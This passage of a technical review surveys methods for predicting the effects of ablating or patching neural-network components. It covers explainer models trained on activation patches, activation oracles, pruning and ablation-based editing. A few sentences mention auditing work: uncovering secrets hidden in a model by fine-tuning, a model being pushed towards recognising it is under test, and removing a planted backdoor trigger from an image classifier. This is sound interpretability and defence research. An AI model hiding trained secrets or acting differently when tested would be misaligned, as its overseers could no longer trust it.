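They compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to the weights. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. One trained on 10 examples did better near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. They describe the edit as a proof of concept and say they picked the task because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons. Manual editing could still be useful when there are few labelled examples or when someone needs to know exactly what changed.

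The paper lists other limits. The model is small, and applying VPD to larger ones will probably require better adversarial searches and causal importance functions. Most values of g are close to 0 or 1, so they give little information about how much a piece matters. Many mechanisms need several pieces, but the grouping method only considers pieces that are important at the same position in the text.

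### Separating the predictor from the components

Fitting a regression to predict the effect of ablating a convolution filter does not change the filter, but training in SPD and VPD can change the components as well as the predictor. If ablating a component damages the output, training can raise its g, or it can move the computation into another component and leave g low. A low g may therefore mean that the original network did not need that computation for the input, that training moved the computation elsewhere, or that the prediction is wrong.

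Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights limits these changes but still allows more than one answer. In the toy network with an identity matrix, for example, the matrix's two pieces could lie along many different pairs of directions and still add up to it.

The predictor and the components need different tests. To test the predictor, a researcher can freeze the components and ablate those with a low g on new inputs, using both random and adversarial masks. To test the components, the researcher can repeat the training from several random starts and check whether the same ones appear. This repetition matters because results varied with the seed in the toy networks with several layers.

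## Training language models to predict the results of patching

A causal importance function gives each piece of a network a number. An explainer model instead predicts in words what a patched model will output. Li and colleagues trained such explainers on recorded patches, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as both targets and explainers.

### One patch from start to finish

The prompts come from CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements. Each prompt has a counterfactual partner with a different subject and a different right answer. With Qwen3-8B as the target, one training example works like this:

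1. Run the target on "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of allowed answers: France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". Suppose it answers "France".
2. Run it on the same prompt with "Rome" in place of "Paris", and store the residual stream at "Rome" in the first nine of the 36 layers.
3. Average the nine stored activations into one vector.
4. Run the Paris prompt again, with this vector replacing the residual stream at "Paris" in all nine layers.
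5. Record the result as a sentence. If the answer is now "Italy", the label is that the most likely output would change to "Italy". If it is still "France", the label is that the output would remain unchanged.
6. Give the explainer the Paris prompt, the vector, the layers and the patched word, ask how the output would change, and train it to produce the label.

The vector takes the place of a word in the explainer's input. That input never includes the Rome prompt, so the vector is the explainer's only direct evidence of what the patch inserts.

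Li and colleagues divide the layers into four blocks and patch each block at each position in the text. Averaging the activations across a block's nine layers means the explainer needs only one vector per patch, but the average may not resemble a normal activation in any of those layers.

### How well the explainers predict

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if the explainer correctly predicts both whether the output changes and what the output will be. F1 measures only how well the explainer predicts whether the output changes, combining precision (the share of predicted changes that happen) with recall (the share of actual changes that the explainer predicts). Li and colleagues calculate F1 separately for changes and non-changes, then average the two scores.

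They also ran a similar test on the input. The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint. In this test the explainer receives only text.

| Target | Explainer | Patching, exact match (%) | Patching, F1 | Hint removal, exact match (%) | Hint removal, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
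| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 56.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 | 8.1 | 33.4 |

Training made a large difference, but the untrained models are a weak baseline. The patching data contain roughly equal numbers of changes and non-changes, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 50 and always giving the same answer about 33.

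In every comparison, a trained copy of the target did better than the other model. The gap was largest on hint removal with Qwen as the target, possibly because a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. This method requires no information about what happens inside Qwen, but it does require training. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 929 of 1,395 test questions, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

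### What the explainer relies on

Li and colleagues also trained explainers with one part of the input missing. In the table, each target's own copy is the explainer.

| Explainer's input | Qwen, exact match (%) | Qwen, F1 | Llama, exact match (%) | Llama, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64.0 | 80.2 | 48.6 | 77.5 |
| No vector | 59.9 | 76.5 | 45.2 | 73.9 |
| No layers | 65.0 | 80.0 | 49.7 | 76.9 |
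| No token position | 63.9 | 79.4 | 47.3 | 76.1 |

Leaving the layers or the token position out of the explainer's input made little difference. A model trained to recover the layers and position from the vector and the prompt got both right 98.7% of the time, so an explainer can probably infer them.

Leaving out the activation vector lowered exact match by only 4.1 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. Most of the score therefore comes from the prompt and the location of the patch. In this dataset, whether a patch changes the answer depends heavily on its location. Patching the last token of the subject changed Llama's answer in 449 of 478 test cases in the first eight layers, but in 21 of 77 in the last eight.

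A simple baseline for Llama is a lookup table that predicts the more common training label for each combination of token type and layer block. The published label counts imply that this table would have an F1 of about 74 on the test set, compared with 73.9 for the explainer without the vector and 77.5 with it. If the table also identified which of the listed options was the other prompt's answer, its F1 would be about 82, because every recorded patch at that option changed the output. Neither version of the table can predict what the new answer will be, so exact match is better evidence that the explainer has learned more than the table contains.

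### How far the patching test goes

The test uses only one dataset of facts, and its patches are large. Each patch replaces the whole residual stream at one position across a quarter of the layers, so the results do not show whether an explainer could predict the effect of a single head or neuron. The labels record only the most likely answer, so, like accuracy, they miss effects too small to change that answer.

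The balanced labels also make the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. Li and colleagues balanced them because most patches leave the output unchanged, and an explainer could otherwise do well by always predicting no change. Suppose an explainer correctly identifies 80% of changes and 80% of non-changes. On balanced data, 80% of the changes it predicts are real. If only one patch in ten changes the output, that share falls to 31%.

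The explainer doesn't save compute here either. A real patch takes one run of an 8-billion-parameter model. The explainer is the same size and has to read the same prompt plus a question, then write a sentence. Getting the vector also requires running the target on the other prompt. With four blocks, measuring every location in a 30-token prompt takes only 120 patched runs. An explainer might be worth using for joint patches of many small components, which are too numerous to run, but Li and colleagues did not test any. They recommend checking an explainer's answers against real interventions when the stakes are high.

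### Privileged access or similar activations

Li and colleagues interpret the advantage of a copy of the target model as support for the privileged access hypothesis, according to which models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a more modest explanation, that a model already computes with activations of its own kind, while another model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage follows from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

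If a model has special access to its own workings, its copy should do better than even a close relative, and a good translation should not remove that advantage. If similar activations matter instead, a close relative should do about as well as the copy, and a better translation should help a distant model.

The best evidence comes from a different task, in which explainers describe what kind of text activates a feature (an auxiliary-network unit) of Llama-3.1-8B. When the explainer's activations differ in size from the target's, a projection matrix converts the feature's vector to the explainer's size. With the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the explainer, Li and colleagues compared a randomly initialized projection with one they first trained to map the target's activations to the explainer's for the same text.

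In the table, a language model rated how well each feature description matched a reference description. For full activations, the score is the correlation, times 100, between the real activation pattern and the pattern a simulator predicted from the description.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
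| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

These results mostly favour similarity. Llama-3-8B, a separate model with nearly the same activations, did as well as the target's own copy. Pre-training the projection improved the 70-billion-parameter model's score on full activations by a factor of 2.7. That model still did worse than the copy, but its activations were also still quite different from the target's after the projection. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 at describing features, compared with 43.5 for the target's own copy.

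Similarity also explains why the copy learns faster, since a model that first has to learn a translation should need more examples. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

However, similar activations cannot explain all of the advantage on patching. Qwen's copy had an exact match of 59.9% even without the vector, when it had no activation to translate, compared with 54.1% for Llama with the vector. The copy may be better at predicting which answer Qwen would give. Training Llama without the vector too would show how much of the gap comes from this, but Li and colleagues do not report that test.

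Which of these accounts is right affects which models can explain the target. If similarity is enough, a more capable model could do so with a better projection, but if special access is needed, the explainer has to be a copy of the target.

### Mixed results from later tests

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested more broadly for privileged access and did not find it. They used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in a model's replies, edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour occurred in new replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

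They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each learned from 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, from the same number about the other model. The model trained on itself did no better than the one trained on the other in either direction.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from the hint-removal result, which used the same pair of models. The effect may be fragile, or more varied behaviour may require more training data before any advantage appears. The difference between the tasks could also matter, because answering a multiple-choice question without its hint reveals most of what the explainer needs to predict, while there is no similar shortcut for predicting how often an error will appear in a long reply.

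By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable.

### When the explainer changes

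Training also changes the explainer, so an explainer that starts as a copy of the target gradually becomes a different model. Li and colleagues keep the target fixed, and their labels always describe the original model. This is suitable for predicting the results of patching a frozen model, but not necessarily for training a model to report on itself.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem using changes to the input, such as removing a hint. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, and its explanations changed accordingly. When the original and trained models' behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations favoured its current behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals.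 Without the penalty, its explanations matched the original model better than the trained one.

Li and colleagues' training objective has no such penalty, so it should favour the original model, as they intended. But Guo and colleagues' result means that anyone training an explainer should check which version of the model it describes. The same pattern may not hold for patches, since Guo and colleagues trained only on questions about inputs.

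They did use patching to examine how the explanations arise. They patched activations between prompts that had the same hint but led to different behaviour, and measured how much each patch changed the answer and the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty.

This suggests that answers and explanations depend on some of the same activations, but it doesn't show that the explanation draws on the reason for the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a test of this has to separate the hint's influence from that of the answer it produced. A patch that changes the answer could also change the explanation simply because the explanation depends on the answer.

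### Models that answer questions about activations

Other language models read activations and answer questions about them, but few tests of these readers involve interventions. Some tests add a known vector to the activations and check whether the reader can name it. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a reader that compresses each activation into 16 of 32,768 concepts and uses these to answer questions. They added vectors for 58 concepts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations. Although the reader had not been trained on altered activations, it named the right concept much more often than Llama itself or a similar reader without the compression step.

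Natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into an English description and try to reconstruct the activation from it, have passed similar checks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that pushing a model towards or away from recognising a test changed the descriptions as expected. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also considers whether the injected vectors affect the model's output, and excludes the concept of xylophones because adding its vector does not make the Qwen model talk about them.

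These tests show that a reader can detect a change already in the activations it receives, which is a different task from predicting how the change will affect the output. One case from Huang and colleagues comes closer to prediction. Llama often calls 9.11 larger than 9.9, and the reader mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about these comparisons. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, and this intervention supports the reader's answer.

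Activation oracles are language models trained to answer a wider range of questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about hidden instructions, classifying texts and predicting nearby words. None of these tasks involves predicting the result of an intervention. The oracles did well at uncovering secrets that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, such as a word the model was trained not to say.

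In a 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for interpreting activations help to predict the effects of prompt edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, Claude could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a set of labelled features. It could not use patching, because that would have come close to running the experiment. None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone.

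With the autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference. Its descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour, but included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In one case, Gemma had filled in "xqc", a well-known streamer's name, as the channel in a request to a streaming service, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and Opus lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter, although the edit removed the behaviour completely.

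Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would also need access to the weights or circuits. Alternatively, the activations may contain the information but the tools do not extract it, in which case training them on measured interventions could help.

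## Using predicted effects to prune and edit models

Pruning shrinks a network by permanently removing weights or components, and choosing which to remove means predicting the effects of ablating them. Researchers usually judge a pruning method by how well the smaller network performs, often after further training, rather than by how closely the predictions match measured effects. Editing by ablation also uses predictions, to find components whose removal changes one behaviour without affecting the others.

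### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, pruned a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. They approximated the training error E with a second-order Taylor expansion. If each weight u_i changes by δu_i, the error changes by about

δE ≈ Σ_i g_i δu_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii δu_i² + ½ Σ_(i≠j) h_ij δu_i δu_j,

where the g_i are first derivatives of the error and the h_ij are second derivatives. The full table of second derivatives has over six million entries, so they made three simplifying assumptions:

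- Training has converged, so the first derivatives are zero and the first sum disappears.
- The effects of deleting several weights add up, so the third sum disappears.
- The error is close to quadratic, so higher-order terms don't matter.

Deleting weight k changes it by −u_k, which leaves a predicted effect, or saliency, of

s_k = ½ h_kk u_k².

A large weight can therefore be safer to delete than a small one. A weight of 2 with a second derivative of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 4 has a saliency of 0.5.

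Le Cun and colleagues also found that the predicted error agreed well with the actual error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that, the actual error rose faster than predicted, which they attributed to the interactions and higher-order terms left out of the prediction. Retraining let them delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance.

Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993) drops the second assumption and keeps the interactions between pairs of weights. The method can still miss backups. In the running example, if the error is (8 − y)²/2 and the switches are treated as weights, C has a saliency of 2, which is exactly how much the error rises when C is removed. A and B each have a saliency of 0. The pair also has a saliency of 0, because the second derivative linking them is zero in the intact network, but removing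 both raises the error by 18.

### Scores from first derivatives

After training, the first derivatives average out to about zero over the training data, but they are usually not zero for a single example. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used this to score convolution filters. If a filter's output on one example consists of M numbers z_m, and C is the loss, the score is

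| (1/M) Σ_m z_m · ∂C/∂z_m |,

averaged over examples. Apart from the absolute value and the division by M, this is attribution patching with zero as the replacement. The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling. If removing a filter would raise the loss by 2 on half the examples and lower it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is 0, but the filter clearly matters.

To test the score, Molchanov and colleagues ablated filters one at a time and ranked them by the size of the measured change in loss. The table gives the rank correlation between this ranking and several predictions, across all layers.

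| Network and task | Weight size | Optimal Brain Damage | First-order score | First-order score, rescaled by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The raw score is poor for comparing filters in different layers because its scale depends on a filter's depth. Rescaling fixes most of this, and the rescaled score did best in all tests except those on ImageNet, where even weight size worked better.

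Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, estimated a filter's importance by multiplying each of its weights by that weight's gradient, squaring the products and adding them up. On ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet, these estimates had a rank correlation above 0.93 with measured importance. They removed 30% of a ResNet-101's weights, which cut its computation by 40% and its accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

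However, they retrained the network as they pruned it, usually removing about 2% of the filters at a time because each filter's contribution changed as others were removed. The running example shows why small steps help. The single effects of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 2, so removing the two lowest at once leaves an output of 2. If we remove only A and measure again, B's effect is 6 and C's is still 2, so we remove C next, which leaves an output of 6.

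### Fitting a regression to pruned language models

Kolawole, Dery and colleagues (2024), in *Everybody Prune Now*, introduced Bonsai, which prunes a language model without computing gradients. Like COAR, it fits a linear regression to the results of random masks, but it adds a penalty on large coefficients. The components are attention heads and single dimensions of MLP layers. There are about 70,000 candidates and at most a thousand or so masks, so random masks alone would reveal little about most of them. Bonsai therefore uses a cheaper score to decide where to look:

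1. Score every component from ordinary runs, for example by multiplying the size of its weights by the size of its activations.
2. Protect the highest-scoring components in each layer, leaving twice as many candidates as this round will remove.
3. Draw masks that switch off half the candidates, and pair each mask with its opposite, so that every candidate is off in exactly half the runs.
4. Fit the regression and delete the candidates with the lowest coefficients.
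5. Repeat until the model is small enough.

Each mask removes about as much of the model as the round will delete, so Bonsai uses its predictor at the same ablation fraction it was fitted on. The next table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2 after Bonsai removed half of the model. The settings differ somewhat between experiments, but the first three rows are directly comparable.

| Version | Perplexity |
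|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 405.7 |
| Random masks, no regression | 146.6 |
| Random masks and regression, 200 masks | 61.6 |
| Random masks and regression, 1,000 masks | 22.1 |
| Main version, before further training | 19.5 |
| Main version, after further training | 8.9 |
| Original model | 5.1 |

The regression clearly adds information, and using more masks helps a great deal. With only 50, the pruned model did not work at all. Further training closed most of the remaining gap, so the final perplexity depends on much more than the quality of the predictions.

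Bonsai also shows that components predicted to matter little for general text can still be essential for arithmetic. Kolawole and colleagues used Phi-2's performance on general text to choose which 35% of the model to remove, then retrained it on general text. Its average on multiple-choice tests fell from 62.6% to 52.7%, but its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 54.8% to 6.4%. Adding 8,000 mathematics problems to the retraining data raised the GSM8K score to 27.7%.

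### Searching for a set of heads

Another approach is to search for a good mask directly, without a predictor. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) does this to make Qwen3 models faster on long texts. It restricts some heads to the latest 1,024 tokens and lets the others attend to the whole text, so a 0 in the mask means that a head is short-range, rather than deleted.

Searching over hundreds of heads at once would take too many runs, so BOSCH splits the problem. It first tests how much restricting heads in each layer hurts performance, then sets a quota of heads to restrict in each layer, and finally searches for the best heads to restrict in groups of layers with the same quota. Every step uses measured performance on artificial tasks that require finding a fact in a long text. The table compares BOSCH's results on a benchmark of similar tasks with those of the best of six methods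 that rank the heads once and restrict them in that order.

| Heads restricted | 8B model, BOSCH | 8B model, best ranking | 14B model, BOSCH | 14B model, best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.9 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| 50% | 90.3 | 89.3 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| 75% | 72.7 | 64.9 | 83.6 | 71.6 |
| 87.5% | 42.5 | 33.9 | 47.2 | 46.9 |

A ranking is almost as good as a search when few heads change, but it can be much worse when 75% of them do. One reason is that the best choice of heads depends on how many must change. Between 26% and 30% of the heads that BOSCH restricted at 25% were not in its selection at 50%. A fixed ranking would have kept all of them, and an unrelated selection would have left out about half. Some of this turnover may come from randomness in the search, which could be measured by repeating the search at the same percentage.

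### Damage at removal and after retraining

A predictor of ablation effects estimates the damage immediately after a component is removed. If the network will be retrained, the damage that remains after retraining matters more, and it can be almost unrelated to the immediate damage.

Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tested whether better predictions of the loss lead to better networks after retraining. They pruned individual weights from three image classifiers, removing more than 95% of the weights in at least two of them. Their scores included the weight's size and a quadratic estimate like that of Optimal Brain Damage, except that it kept the first derivatives and so did not assume that training had converged. Recalculating the scores up to 140 times during pruning greatly reduced the damage from removing weights.

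| Network | Change in loss at removal, weight size | Change in loss at removal, quadratic | Added error after retraining, weight size | Added error after retraining, quadratic | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 2.02 | 1.05 | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.67 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 0.2 points | −0.1 points | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.23 | 1.22 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.20 |

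The last column relates the change in loss at removal to the added error after retraining, across all the pruned networks. On CIFAR-10, the quadratic score roughly halved the initial damage, but a single pass through the training data erased the advantage. The choice of weights still mattered, since the CIFAR-10 networks never recovered from random pruning. The score had to be good enough to avoid disastrous choices, but predicting the loss more accurately brought little further benefit.

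*Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (Feng, Tao and Wang, 2024) reports a larger test with 37,000 trained models. The test used measured losses instead of predictions, so errors in a predictor cannot explain the results. For each way of pruning a network, the researchers recorded the training loss just after pruning and the test accuracy after retraining. They then calculated Kendall's correlation between the two, which would be −1 if a lower loss always led to a higher accuracy.

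One study tested all 252 ways of removing half the filters from one layer of a tiny digit classifier with ten filters per layer. The correlation between loss at removal and final accuracy ranged from −0.51 to −0.60, depending on the layer. It weakened to −0.14 when the study removed half the filters from all three convolutional layers. In three larger classifiers, the correlation was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19, so a lower loss at removal did not predict higher final accuracy. In one of them, a VGG19, 71% of the randomly pruned networks ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss at removal.

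For the larger networks, Feng and colleagues could only compare random ways of removing half the filters. Even the best of a thousand random choices is probably far from the best possible one, so the test gives little evidence about masks that a good predictor would find. BOSCH provides some evidence that the initial choice can matter. After further training on 2.5 billion tokens, its models still did better on a broad set of long-text tasks than those based on the strongest fixed ranking.

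Feng and colleagues also note that predicted loss remains useful for methods that prune without retraining. For methods that do retrain, they found that performance measured after a little retraining predicts the final result much better than performance measured before any. A predictor could therefore learn from masked networks that have been briefly retrained, although each training example would take more compute to prepare.

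### Removing a block or training without it

Retraining can also mean training the smaller network from scratch. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared this with ablation in convolutional networks that label each position in a long sequence. On simulated genomes, ablating the blocks that combine information from distant positions lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, but networks trained without those blocks were only 4.2 points less accurate than the full network. The accuracy drop from ablation was thus 8.3 times as large as the drop from training without the blocks. On real human genomes, it was 16.1 times as large.

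The difference came mostly from normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread. In these networks, the layers calculated both over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of the rest. Ablating a block also removed its normalisation layers and disrupted this summary, but a network trained without the block learned to get the summary from its other normalisation layers. When Tian changed the layers to stop using the whole sequence, ablation gave a figure only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as retraining did.

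Transformers usually normalise each position separately, so this problem should not affect most language models. But any importance score learned from ablations describes how much the trained network relies on a component, which may be far more than the task requires.

### Editing image classifiers by ablation

Shah and colleagues used COAR's coefficients to edit image classifiers without retraining them. Their method, COAR-Edit, needs some target images, where the behaviour should change, and some reference images, where it should not. It works as follows:

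1. Fit COAR's coefficients for every target and reference image.
2. For each component, compare its coefficients on the two sets of images with a t-test.
3. Ablate the k components with the highest scores to make the model worse on the target images, or the k with the lowest scores to make it better.

The score of component i is

τ_i = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the component's coefficients, n is the number of images, and T and R stand for target and reference. Dividing by the spread favours components with consistent effects. Suppose there are 100 images in each set. A component that averages 0.5 on the targets and 0.1 on the references, with a standard deviation of 1, scores 2.8. One that averages 0.3 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 7.1, although its average effect is smaller.

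| Accuracy measured on | Filters ablated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class to be forgotten ("chain-link fence") | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
| Worst-performing group, bird photographs (Waterbirds) | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Worst-performing group, faces (CelebA) | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| Images containing a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |

In the last test, Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half the aeroplane images in the training data, so the model learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. Ten pairs of images, with and without the square, were enough to find the 25 filters. Ablating them changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one point. Making the model forget the fence class also left overall accuracy intact, but the CelebA edit lowered it by 5 points.

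Some edits carried over to new kinds of images. Shah and colleagues edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to stop words added to a picture from misleading it. They used images with artificially added text to choose which components to edit, and the edit raised accuracy on such images from 51% to 89%. It also raised accuracy on photographs with real misleading text from 54% to 86%.

These results are good evidence that the coefficients can identify useful components, including for images not used to choose them. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the coefficients with fine-tuning would allow more precise changes, and they do not present ablation as the best way to edit a model.

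### Finding a component and knowing where to edit

COAR-Edit works by ablating components, the same operation used to train its predictor. Many other edits rewrite weights to add new information, and importance scores may be a poor guide to where to make those changes.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a language model shows which layer to edit. They located facts with causal tracing, which is patching on a prompt whose subject has been corrupted with noise, and then edited the facts by changing the weights of different MLP layers. The tracing results did not usefully indicate which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

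*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that edits confined to the components that look up a fact were harder to undo than edits confined to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. They also held up better when the question took another form. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found a case where well-optimised edits at random locations worked as well as adjusting the whole model, so a successful edit need not mean that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

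### Judging a predictor by the pruned or edited model

When a pruned model works well, the predictor probably scored the most important components above the pruning cutoff. Its individual estimates could still be badly wrong, because pruning depends only on which components fall below that cutoff. If the network has many redundant components, quite different rankings may all produce a good model.

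Choosing the components with the lowest predicted effects also leads to underestimating the damage from removing them. Suppose 1,000 heads each have a true effect of 1, and the predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 100 lowest predictions would average about 0.12, so the predicted damage from removing those heads would be about 12. The actual damage would be 100, even if the heads didn't interact. Comparing predicted and actual error for the deleted weights, as Le Cun and colleagues did, can reveal this underestimate.

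A fair test of a predictor compares it, before any retraining, with another method that removes the same number of components. Butler and colleagues came close to this when they compared ProxySPEX with the Lasso, because both methods learned from the same number of masks. Random sets of the same size are a useful minimum standard. For an edit, the test should also compare the predicted and measured changes on the reference images, since an edit can succeed on its target and still have side effects that were not predicted.

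## Testing predictions on ablations, inputs and models not seen in training

Pruning or editing a model according to a predictor tests the predictor only on the components it selects. A more direct test is to run new ablations and compare the measured outputs with the predicted ones. The runs have to be new because a regression with more coefficients than training masks can match all its training runs exactly and still predict new ones badly. A good score on new masks applies only to the inputs, task and model tested, so anyone who wants to use the predictor on others has to test it on those too.

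### A test procedure

1. Set aside some masks and some inputs before fitting anything. Use part of them to choose settings such as the penalty, and keep the rest for the final score.
2. Run the real ablations for those masks.
3. Score the predictor alongside simpler methods with the same compute budget. Leave-one-out uses its budget on N single ablations. Gradients need only a few runs, so spend the rest on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.
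4. Keep the predictor fixed, change one condition (the ablation fraction, the replacement value, the input, the task or the model), and score it again.
5. Fit a new predictor under the changed condition and score that too.

The last step helps explain a lower score. If the new predictor does well, the old one failed to generalize to the new condition. If both do badly, the new condition is harder to predict.

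Random masks rarely remove all the backups for one function, so the test should also include masks chosen to cause large errors, like VPD's adversarial ablations. Random sets of components are still useful as a control, but a single draw can be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reported a result of 36% for one random control in Pythia 1B, but eight further draws averaged 8%. According to the paper, a single draw is adequate when the control's effect is small and always in the same direction.

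*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) follows much of this procedure. It uses single ablations to sort heads into those that write an answer and those that cancel it. It then fixes the two groups and ablates them, separately and together, on 500 new prompts.

### What each score rewards

Suppose ablating five components lowers the output by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. One predictor predicts half of each effect, giving 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another predicts 0, 2, 6, 5 and 7.

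| Score | Halved effects | Small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| R² | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-two recall | 100% | 50% |

Correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, whatever its slope, so the first predictor gets a perfect score even though its predictions are off by half. R² penalises predicted effects of the wrong size because it compares the predictor's squared errors with those from always predicting the average.

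Mean absolute error is in the same units as the output, but it can be misleadingly low when most components have no effect. If five of 1,000 heads each have an effect of 10 and the rest have none, predicting zero for every head gives a mean absolute error of only 0.05.

Top-k recall is the share of the k most important components that also appear in the predictor's top k. It is useful for finding components to study, but it doesn't account for the sizes of the effects, so swapping two nearly equal components across the cutoff counts as a full mistake.

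Rank correlation has a similar limit because it compares only order. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores how strongly each component of Pythia-6.9B influences later attention heads and MLP blocks, and measures how much perplexity changes when that influence is cut off. Within layers, the rank correlation between the score and the change in perplexity was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP blocks. The scores therefore rank components within a layer well, but they do not forecast how much perplexity will change.

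Pooling runs from different inputs can also inflate a predictor's correlation. Suppose one image has margins around 10 and another around 2. A predictor that outputs only each image's average margin will correlate highly with the measured margins across all the runs, even though it uses no information about the components. Shah and colleagues avoid this by computing the correlation for each image separately and then averaging.

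### Larger ablations

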